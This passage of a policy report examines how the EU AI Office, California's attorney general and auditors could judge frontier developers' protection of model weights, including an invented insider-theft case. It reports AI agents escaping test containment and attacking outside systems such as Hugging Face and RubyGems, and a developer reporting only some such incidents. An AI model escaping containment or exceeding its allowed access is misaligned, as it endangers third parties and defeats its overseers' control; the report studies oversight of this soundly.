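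The Code may also influence how security is judged outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter could shape expectations worldwide by serving as a minimum standard of practice. A California lawyer who needs to prove what "industry-standard" security means for frontier developers could point out that most of them have agreed to plan for attacks by ten professionals with €1 million.

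The AI Act lets companies rely on the Code until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. The act sets no deadline for the standard.

A harmonised standard could make security easier or harder to judge, depending on who writes it and how. If it specifies which attackers a developer must withstand and which tests it must pass, the AI Office will have less to dispute with developers. If it resembles ISO 27001, a developer could gain the presumption of conformity without being able to stop an attack by a state.

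### Whether developers should choose their attackers

Developers know far better than any official where their weights are, which engineers need them and which intrusions have nearly succeeded. Threats also change faster than lawmakers can revise a text. The second version of the Code warned that a fixed set of safety measures could likewise become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". If the Code had declared SL3 sufficient in 2025, a company could still be relying on that in 2026 while attackers used AI agents to do the work of many people.

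But this is mostly an argument for letting developers choose their controls. A company can know every machine in its own data centre and still not know how much a foreign intelligence service will spend to get in. It also has a reason to underestimate that amount, because it pays for the extra security while other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft.

Supporters of the Code can reply that it sets a minimum standard and that the AI Office can compare companies. The AI Office receives each Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, so it can ask why one company ignores an attacker that all the others plan for. This comparison works well for catching a single laggard but poorly if every company leaves out intelligence services. People outside the AI Office may not notice that omission, because companies can remove sensitive details from the summaries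 they publish.

AI agents are also making it easier, at least on paper, for attackers to exceed the minimum. The minimum covers attackers "roughly comparable to" ten professionals, which would include two criminals whose AI agents do the work of eight more. Ten criminals with the same agents might be as capable as a much larger team, and a company could argue that they exceed the minimum, so it never promised to stop them. The AI Office's best answer is that such criminals are now "expected threat actors" too.

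The AI Office could avoid much of this argument by publishing, perhaps once a year, a description of the attackers that developers should expect. Companies would still choose their own controls and could explain why a particular attacker did not apply to them. The Code's chairs asked for something close to this in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wanted a review about every two years, emergency updates in rare cases, and continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as things change. But the AI Office would need help from the member states' intelligence agencies to write useful guidance on attackers.

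## How the EU AI Office gathers facts and uses its powers

The AI Office can compare a developer's defences with the developer's Security Goal, but it must first find out what those defences are. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the European Commission, acting through the Office, demand information, evaluate models and require changes. Article 101 lets it impose fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by 6 December the Commission had publicly used only the power to demand information.

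### What developers send unasked

A provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The notification does not cover security, but it gives the Office early notice that there will soon be weights worth stealing, so the Office can ask how the provider will protect them.

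Signatories of the Code of Practice also send the Office their frameworks and Model Reports, which set out their Security Goals and protections. But each company writes both documents itself, so they describe its network as its security team understands it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against, because providers still partly decide what counts as safe. Several non-profits and researchers made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes. They wrote that the act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

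Incident reports are more likely to reveal weaknesses that a company would rather not describe. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories of the Code promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights. California requires a report of stolen weights only if someone dies or is hurt. But the company has to notice the theft, and it makes the first decision about whether a breach is serious.

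OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but it did not report every incident involving them. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent security researchers revealed that incident. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for exploitable vulnerabilities. OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as a makeshift forum.

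The act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to be reportable, so OpenAI's narrow reading may be lawful. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The narrow reading leaves out evidence that is useful for judging the security of model weights. An agent that reaches a website it was not supposed to reach has found a way out of the developer's network, and a thief might be able to send the weights out the same way.

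The Office can learn of possible violations from people who work with AI providers as well as from the companies themselves. It has launched a secure tool for such reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). "People working with providers" seems to include contractors, whom SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out. The Office promises confidentiality, but an engineer in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law for protection against dismissal.

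### The technical compliance dialogue

The Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. These are informal exchanges in which its staff ask how a provider assesses and reduces risks, and the provider explains or changes its practices. The Office held them throughout the year before its enforcement powers began, and has said it will continue and perhaps intensify them. It may turn to its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

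A dialogue suits questions about security because a good answer often leads to another question. Suppose a company reports that only 200 employees can access its model weights. The Office might ask how many of them need that access, whether any can copy the weights on their own, and what happens to their accounts when they change jobs. An engineer could answer these questions in an afternoon, while a formal exchange of letters might take months.

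But the company chooses whom to send and what to show, and the Office can't fine it for keeping quiet in a voluntary conversation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. This is first-hand evidence, since Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in dealings with the Office, but those clients benefit from lenient supervision.

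### Requests for information under Article 91

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. For security, that could include network diagrams, lists of people with access to the weights, the results of past break-in tests and records of who opened the weight files. The request can be much more specific than the headings of a Model Report, and a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

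The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the security questions were meant to find out whether developers had good cybersecurity and good physical protection for their models' infrastructure, and how they prevented humans or AI from stealing the models (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

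This was a promising start, because Virkkunen asked directly about theft of the model. None of the American state laws gives an attorney general a regular way to ask about that. Virkkunen didn't name the companies. She said that only some of the most advanced developers had received the request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others. The Commission has not published any company's answers.

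If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. A company that answers every question with a vague but true sentence is harder to deal with. For example, "We restrict access to the weights and monitor unusual transfers" could describe excellent or very poor security. The Office can ask narrower questions, but at some point it has to inspect the company's security itself.

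### Whether an evaluation reaches the network and the building

The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. The article lets it request access through the model's programming interface or "other technical means, including source code" (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

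Access to a model and its source code helps testers find out what the model can do, but reveals little about who could steal the weights. For example, a tester could ask a model to write computer viruses without learning whether the data centre is locked.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), detailed rules in force since 10 August, goes considerably further. Access may cover the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. It may also include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder a proper evaluation.

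Employee-level access could allow a realistic test of security against insiders. An expert with an ordinary researcher's account could look for the weight files, see whether the system requires a second person's approval, and try to send out a harmless file of the same size. If the file arrives, the developer's limits on outgoing data have failed.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model. The Office can make a fairly good case that this includes testing a company's network, though a developer might object that it does not. An evaluation may serve to check whether the provider meets its obligations, and one of these is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This argument works well for the machines that hold the weights but is weaker for an office network or a personnel database, and nobody has yet tested it in court.

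The rules on evaluations give the Commission no right to enter buildings or question employees, although the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets it do both. Even with such a right, EU officials would have no power to search premises in the United States. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. This would come closer to solving the problem, but the developers or the American government might refuse.

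| Part of the security | What an Article 91 request can obtain | What Article 92 access can add | What the Office still cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network around the weights | Diagrams, access logs, reports of earlier break-in tests | A direct look at the hosting infrastructure; tests from an employee's account | Probably office laptops and other systems that don't host the model |
| Buildings and hardware | Written procedures, records of visitors and suppliers | Remote inspection of how the machines are set up | Guards and doors; whether somebody tampered with a server before delivery |
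| Staff | Vetting policies, lists of people with access | Whether accounts match the policy | Whether staff follow the rules when nobody is looking |

The rules also create a security problem. The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that would trace the Commission's access, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Confidentiality matters because a company that can watch the tests can prepare for them. But logs are one of the main ways to notice a theft. If a foreign intelligence service took over an evaluator's account while this logging was off, it would have a route to the weights that the developer was not logging.

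Before appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have information security protocols, and the experts must follow suitable ones. The rules do not say which attackers those protocols should stop, so the Commission will have to decide. It has not yet decided which attackers companies' security should stop either.

### Required measures and binding commitments

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before using these powers, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

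The act's wording could make it hard for the Commission to order better security. In the version adopted in 2024, the Commission's power to require compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU, but not to Article 55. To require stronger protection for weights, the Commission would probably have to use its separate power to order measures against a systemic risk, which applies only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. An evaluation that examined only the model's abilities might not support an order about the network around it.

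Binding commitments avoid much of this difficulty. A developer might agree to cut the number of people who can copy its weights from 200 to 20, or to let outside specialists attempt a break-in every year. The Office could check both, but a promise of "adequate" protection would leave it with the same problem that defeated the FTC's order in *LabMD*. If the developer broke a commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

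Withdrawal is the Commission's most drastic power but probably its least useful against theft. If the Commission removed a poorly protected model from the European market, the weights would still be on the same servers in the United States, behind the same defences. Losing European customers would push the company to improve, but it would not protect the weights in the meantime. The Commission's detailed rules also let it act on a preliminary finding, before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm. The rules give stopping a model's sale as an example, but that would not protect the weights either. An emergency order to take the weights offline or limit who can open them would do more good, and the rules' wording may be broad enough to allow one.

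### Fines under Article 101

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates the maximum at over €9 billion, thousands of times the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or refusing access, but Article 101 as adopted in 2024 sets the same 3 percent maximum for those failures.

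The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Judging negligence means asking what a careful developer would have done. A company that missed an unknown software flaw may not have been negligent, but one whose engineers had warned for a year that a spy could copy the weights would have a much weaker defence.

Fining a company takes time because the Commission must first send it the preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give it access to the case file. The file could contain details of other developers' security if the Commission has used them for comparison. The rules generally limit full access to named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company, which protects trade secrets reasonably well.

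The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing failure the period starts only when the failure ends. This helps when model weights are stolen, because the theft may stay secret for a long time. If a developer left its weights exposed from 2026 to 2028 and a theft came to light in 2032, the Commission could still fine the developer.

### The exemption for research

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers have argued since the summer about how this applies to an agent that escapes from a laboratory test and attacks real systems. MLex (2026) reported that such incidents had led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the act needs updating. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the exemption probably puts the attack on Hugging Face outside the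 act's reporting rules. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies in effect that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

This dispute could matter even more for theft, because a developer's best model is often unreleased and is probably the one a foreign intelligence service would most want. If the exemption covers that model completely, the Office could demand strong protection for models already released but would have no say over the best one until its launch.

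The Office could answer that the two models usually sit on the same network, so anyone who can steal the unreleased one can probably steal the one on sale too. It could add that signatories of the Code promise to protect a model during development. But the Code can't extend the act's legal reach, and a company resisting an inspection of its training systems would have a serious argument.

### The Office's staff and experts

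Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That is a much stronger team than California's attorney general appears to have for frontier AI.

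The safety unit, with 40 staff, is still small for the job. It has to consider biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, as well as theft. If ten of the 40 worked only on security and there were five leading developers, each developer would get two people. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a non-profit, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the unit's current size, although the two figures may not count the same jobs.

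The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in July, has given the Office more work. It now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It must therefore check whether chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine, and whether certain services use prohibited forms of manipulation. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December. The Office has also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of this work will involve visible victims and complaints, so it may be hard to keep staff on the less visible problem of stolen weights.

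The AI Office can get help from the outside experts on its Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June, and they have experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Most work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In November the panel discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. These topics did not include the security of developers' own networks as a separate item.

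The Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, specializes in the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. The European Commission says the Office has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one contract for evaluating AI agents. His expertise and this outside help strengthen the Office's ability to test models, but judging whether a spy could bribe a system administrator takes people with a different background.

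The Commission may hire such people as independent experts, either through a public call or directly from the panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The developer neither chooses nor pays these experts, which addresses the conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits. But the independence check could rule out many of the best candidates, because the specialists who know frontier developers' networks have often worked for those developers recently.

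ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. So far, ENISA's public role has mostly concerned models' abilities. Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, have been testing Chinese models with downloadable weights alongside American and European ones. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, but the EU got access to the company's most powerful model only months later, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

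The Office can learn from such tests how much AI helps attackers, and therefore whether defences that were adequate last year still are. ENISA can also advise on good security practice. But it is not an intelligence service, so the Office would still depend on national agencies to share what they know about foreign spies.

### The record from August to December 2026

The Commission's public statements have become firmer. On 31 July, two days before its powers began, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026)). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern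 mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models attacked outside organizations during tests. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in October by *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

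The Scientific Panel then contributed questions, and the Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the escape had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Asking for every case is sensible after OpenAI's selective reporting. The answers might also show whether the same weakness, such as an unguarded password, kept appearing.

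Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, Article 92 evaluation, required measure or fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. Some evaluations or talks could be under way in private.

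### The pace of the Digital Services Act

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act is the best guide to how the AI Office may use its powers. The Act's duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December and soon opened others.

| Company and subject | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU, August 2024 | Under 4 months |
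| AliExpress, illegal products and other risks | March 2024 | Binding commitments on part of the case, June 2025 | 15 months |
| X, misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data | December 2023 | €120 million fine on this part of the case, December 2025 | Almost 2 years |

If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December, it will have started about as quickly as it did with X. At the pace of the X case, it would impose a fine around the end of 2028. By then the company would have replaced the models involved several times, though it might still use the same buildings and much of the same network.

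The AI Office may take longer than the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, which, Christoph points out, had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. Some of that team's evidence was easy to collect, since anyone with an account could see how X awarded its badges, whereas the Office has to get evidence about a developer's defences from the developer. But the TikTok case shows that a company may give in within months when the Commission objects to one specific thing that the company can easily drop. A developer could commit just as quickly to removing unnecessary access to its weights.

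### Private dialogue and public precedent

Developers have good reasons to prefer private talks, and some of those reasons also serve the public. An engineer is more likely to admit that a backup server is badly protected if the admission will not appear in a lawsuit. The company can then fix the server that week, before thieves learn of the weakness. Once proceedings begin, lawyers check every answer and officials may learn little, as OpenAI's alleged replies to California's subpoenas illustrate.

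But OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents did not satisfy the AI Office either. Dialogue probably works best for routine questions, when a company has little to hide and wants a good relationship with its supervisor. After an embarrassing failure, the company has more reason to be careful, and the threat of a fine becomes more useful.

When the Office relies on private dialogue, other developers also don't learn what it expects. If it persuades one company that it must plan for attacks by foreign intelligence services, a competitor that plans only for criminals won't find out, and the Office will have to make the same argument again. Worse, the Office might accept the lower goal from a company that argues better, and nobody outside would notice the inconsistency. The FTC's settlements at least came with public complaints that lawyers could study.

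The Office could publish its reasoning without revealing any developer's weaknesses. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a detailed reading of another part of the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risks. It interprets the wording, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a checklist. A similar document on security could explain when a developer should expect a state to attack, and what evidence would show that its defences are good enough. Thieves would learn very little from it, and the Office could cite it in its next dialogue or its first formal case.

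## One weight theft judged by an auditor, an attorney general and the AI Office

In this invented case, a developer has $60 billion in yearly turnover and has spent $500 million on computing power to train a model it has not yet released. It sells an earlier model in the United States and Europe. It holds an ISO 27001 certificate, and in its frontier AI framework it promises "strong protection" for unreleased weights. Copying weights normally requires a colleague's approval, but any of 30 engineers can copy them alone through an old backup system, which raises no alert. The backups hold the weights of both models, and the certificate does not cover the backup system.

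One of the 30 engineers works for a foreign intelligence service. On 1 March the engineer copies the new model's weights and carries them out of the building. The developer discovers the theft on 1 July, while replacing the backup system, and calls the FBI. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

A four-month delay is plausible. US prosecutors showed that Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, had uploaded confidential files about the company's AI technology to a personal account for about a year before Google noticed. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage in January 2026.

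The auditor in this case works under SB 1047, as if Newsom had signed it. California's attorney general and the AI Office work under the law in force in December 2026, and the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

### The auditor

SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning that someone had stolen a model's weights, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The developer would therefore have had until 4 July to report this theft. It would have had no duty to tell the auditor, who might first have heard of it at the yearly audit in, say, October.

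The auditor could then see the unredacted protocol, the access logs and the developer's account of what happened. The bill's definition of an advanced persistent threat includes adversaries who use deception, so the developer could not claim that it only had to stop outside hackers. An intelligence service that places an employee inside a company fits the definition well.

The theft alone would not prove that the security was unreasonable, since a good intelligence service can sometimes defeat reasonable precautions. The backup system is much better evidence. The developer required a second approval everywhere else, so it evidently knew the risk. Extending the rule to the backup system would have been a very small burden, so failing to do it was clearly unreasonable under Hand's formula.

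The auditor would probably report a second failure too. SB 1047 required a protocol specific enough for a third party to check, and "strong protection" is too vague to check. But the attorney general would have to sue for any penalty.

### The attorney general

Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the theft, because it has not killed or injured anyone. The act's 24-hour rule for urgent cases wouldn't apply either, because, according to AGORA, the rule covers only critical safety incidents, and this theft is not yet one.

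The attorney general would therefore probably need a tip. The act's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of weights that causes loss of property, so it fairly clearly protects an engineer whose job is to prevent such thefts.

Suppose an engineer sends a tip in August that the company broke its framework. The attorney general can subpoena the access logs, the design of the backup system and the approval rules. Getting them might take months if the developer resists, as the California Attorney General says OpenAI did.

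SB 53 doesn't specify an attacker, but it requires the developer's framework to cover unauthorized transfers by "internal or external parties", so the developer can't claim it never promised to protect against insiders. The dispute would be about what counts as "strong". The state's best evidence is the developer's own approval rule, which suggests that the company did not consider a single engineer's word strong protection.

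The developer would cite its certificate, which might show good faith. Good faith is a defence to the charge of making a misleading statement but not to the charge of breaking the framework. The certificate would help less if the executives knew that it left out the backups. A court could well find one violation and perhaps two, though the word "strong" is vague enough that the developer might win.

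The attorney general would probably add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. An injunction is less useful here than in the OpenAI case because the developer has already replaced the backup system. The state would have to show that similar weaknesses remain elsewhere.

### The AI Office

The company should report the theft to the AI Office by 6 July, because signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the first report covers the dates, the known harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company provides an analysis of the causes later, and sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

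The deadlines have an exception for "exceptional circumstances". The developer might invoke this exception if the FBI asked for secrecy while looking for the engineer's handlers.

Deciding which attackers the developer should have planned for is simpler here than in most cases, because every signatory's Security Goal must cover insiders like this engineer. The Office therefore doesn't have to prove that the developer should have expected a state to attack.

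It is harder to say whether the AI Act protects the stolen model, because the act exempts research before a model goes on the market. The Code's protections apply during development, but its glossary gives the act's definitions priority over its own. The act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes such research models, so the developer could argue that the Code doesn't cover the stolen model either. The Office could reasonably reject that reading because it would remove much of the meaning from the Code's promise to protect a model over its "entire model lifecycle", though a court might not.

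The backup system also held the weights of the model already on sale. The engineer did not take those, but they were just as exposed, so the Office can find that the developer failed to protect that model adequately, whatever the status of the stolen one. It can do so even though the servers are in California, because the act's rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based (European Commission).

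The Office would probably find the developer negligent, because the developer's own approval rule shows what a careful company would have done.

### What each law could cost the developer

The largest possible sanction varies enormously. The last column of the table shows how long the developer takes to bring in that much revenue.

| Law | Condition | Calculation | Maximum | Revenue time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
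| SB 1047, first violation | The violation caused a theft of property | 10% of $500 million | $50 million | 7 hours |
| SB 1047, later violation | The same, after an earlier violation | 30% of $500 million | $150 million | 22 hours |
| SB 53 | A broken framework, a misleading statement and a non-compliant document | 3 × $1 million | $3 million | 26 minutes |
| Unfair Competition Law, counted by day | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice on each of 122 days | 122 × $2,500 | $305,000 | 3 minutes |
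| Unfair Competition Law, counted by customer | The promise misled 1 million customers (invented) | 1 million × $2,500 | $2.5 billion | 15 days |
| AI Act | An intentional or negligent infringement | 3% of $60 billion | $1.8 billion | 11 days |

The theft probably meets the condition for SB 1047's penalty, because the bill required a "theft or misappropriation of property" and did not exclude the developer's own property. The developer would argue that the spy caused the theft, but that hardly makes a control meant to stop thieves less important. The penalty percentage applied to the average market price of the computing power, so a company could not have reduced the penalty by using its own cheap chips.

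It is less clear whether the attorney general could also have collected the 30 percent. If the vague protocol counted as a subsequent violation, and the state could show that the protocol had also contributed to the theft, the total would have been $200 million. The bill did not specify whether two violations proved in one lawsuit could count as a first and a subsequent violation.

Under SB 53 the state does not have to prove harm, but all three violations would be hard to prove on these facts. A realistic penalty is $1 million or $2 million, or up to $122 million if a court counted each day the developer broke its framework as a separate violation.

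The $2.5 billion figure under the Unfair Competition Law is even less realistic. Few customers read a frontier AI framework, and a customer who bought access to the old model may not care who can copy the new one. A court would need evidence that the developer had repeated the promise in its marketing.

The AI Act's figure is also only a maximum. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account the commitments a company has made under the Code. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. X's €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act is a better guide to how large a first fine might be, but even a fine of that size would far exceed any penalty likely under SB 53 in this case.

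### If someone finds the weakness before a theft

Now suppose the developer's own testers discover the open backup system on 1 February, and nobody has copied anything yet. Outside judgment would be most useful at this point, because the weights are still safe.

The SB 1047 auditor could have reported the same violation. The attorney general might also have heard about it directly from the developer, because the bill required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours. These included the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", again if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. But the developer would probably have argued that a weakness nobody had exploited was not yet a failure.

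But without a theft or other harm, the state probably could not have won the $50 million penalty. It would have had to show an imminent threat to public safety, and a missing approval step in a backup system seems too remote a threat. The bill did not require harm or an imminent threat for an injunction, so the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the developer to fix the backup system.

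Under SB 53 the maximum penalty would remain $3 million, because the violations concern promises and statements rather than damage. The Unfair Competition Law would still apply. But the attorney general would be even less likely to find out about the violations, because the developer would have nothing to report and an engineer would have less reason to risk a career over a weakness that the company is about to fix.

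The Code of Practice calls this situation a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss is one of the grounds for updating a Model Report if it materially undermines the signatory's case that its risks are acceptable. The signatory must complete the update within a reasonable time and then give it to the AI Office within five business days. The signatory makes the first judgment about whether its case has been undermined, so it might decide that a weakness it can repair in an afternoon does not count. In that case, the Office would learn of the weakness in the next regular update, or when it asks a question that reveals it.

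Once the AI Office knows of the weakness, it has more possible responses than the auditor or the attorney general. Even if nothing has been stolen, it can demand the test results, accept a binding commitment to require two approvals everywhere, or propose a fine. These powers hardly matter for a missing approval step, which the developer would fix within days anyway, but they matter more for a weakness that takes two years and a new data centre to repair.

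### Who knows what attackers can do

All three judges can assess the open backup system without knowing much about spies. They would need to know more if the backups had required two approvals and the foreign service had got around this by recruiting two engineers or tampering with a server before delivery. Whether the developer should have prevented either attack would depend on how often intelligence services do such things and how much effort they would spend on this company.

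Like intelligence agencies and security firms, developers know a good deal about this. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic learned this by investigating user accounts on its own service, and it decided how much to publish. Anyone who uses such reports to judge developers' security is therefore relying partly on the developers themselves.

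**State attorneys general** can get some access to classified information. Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in 2010, lets federal agencies sponsor security clearances for state officials, normally up to the Secret level. A lawyer in Bonta's office would need a federal agency to agree that they had a need to know. California's attorney general also has a representative at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, alongside the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The centre mainly protects the state's own networks and infrastructure. It might pass on a warning about a new kind of attack, but it has no particular reason to estimate what a foreign service would spend to steal from an AI company.

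SB 53 lets the attorney general send incident reports to the federal government. It can't make federal agencies send anything back.

Even a good briefing would be hard to use in court. The developer has a right to see the evidence against it, and a state court generally can't force a federal employee to testify without the agency's permission. The attorney general's lawyers might learn from a classified briefing that the attack was easy to foresee but still have to prove it with a private expert and public documents.

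**Private auditors** have less access. An American company that wants to handle classified material needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor it, usually because of a classified contract. A yearly audit for a private client under state law would not normally involve such a contract. Some large audit and security firms already hold clearances, but their staff are not allowed to use what they learn on a government contract to judge another client.

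An auditor could learn more by asking the developer what the FBI has told it, though a state law such as SB 1047 could not have entitled auditors to federal secrets. Apart from what the developer shared, auditors would depend on commercial reports and public research, such as RAND's list of about 38 ways to steal model weights.

The federal government has concentrated on helping developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models and is the industry's main government contact for testing. In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* called on CAISI, the defence and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies to work with leading American developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also proposed a centre for sharing intelligence on threats to AI security with critical infrastructure companies.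 Neither proposal mentions state attorneys general or private auditors. If both work as intended, the developer will have better information about its attackers than anyone in California who judges its security.

The UK AI Security Institute has closer ties to intelligence agencies. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. But the institute serves the British government and has no duty to brief an American attorney general or the European Commission.

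**The AI Office** can expect little intelligence from the international network it shares with the American and British institutes. According to Christoph, that network is developing common approaches to evaluation methods and documentation standards.

The AI Office's officials can obtain security clearances through their national authorities, and a 2007 agreement allows the EU and the United States to exchange classified information. Member states also send assessments to the EU's intelligence analysis centre. All of this depends on governments being willing to share, because national security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties. ENISA is easier to consult. Its 2025 threat report analysed almost 4,900 incidents and is useful for learning how attackers usually get in, but it does not cover espionage that nobody detected.

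The Commission would also have trouble basing a fine on secret evidence. In *Kadi* (2013), a case about terrorism sanctions, the EU's Court of Justice held that if the authorities will not disclose evidence to the court, the court must decide the case using only what they have disclosed. Classified intelligence is therefore more useful to the Office for deciding what to ask a developer than for proving a violation.

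A public statement by the intelligence agencies would avoid most of these problems, because auditors, prosecutors and the Office could all quote it. A partial precedent is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and its partners in five countries published in April 2024. It recommends strictly isolating the place where an organization stores model weights, and a judge could cite that advice against the open backup system. But the guidance is mainly for organizations that run AI systems built by others, and it recommends controls without estimating which attackers they would stop. Even a rough estimate of the attackers that frontier developers face would be more useful.

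### The three judges and the five steps

| Step | Auditor under SB 1047 | California's attorney general | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
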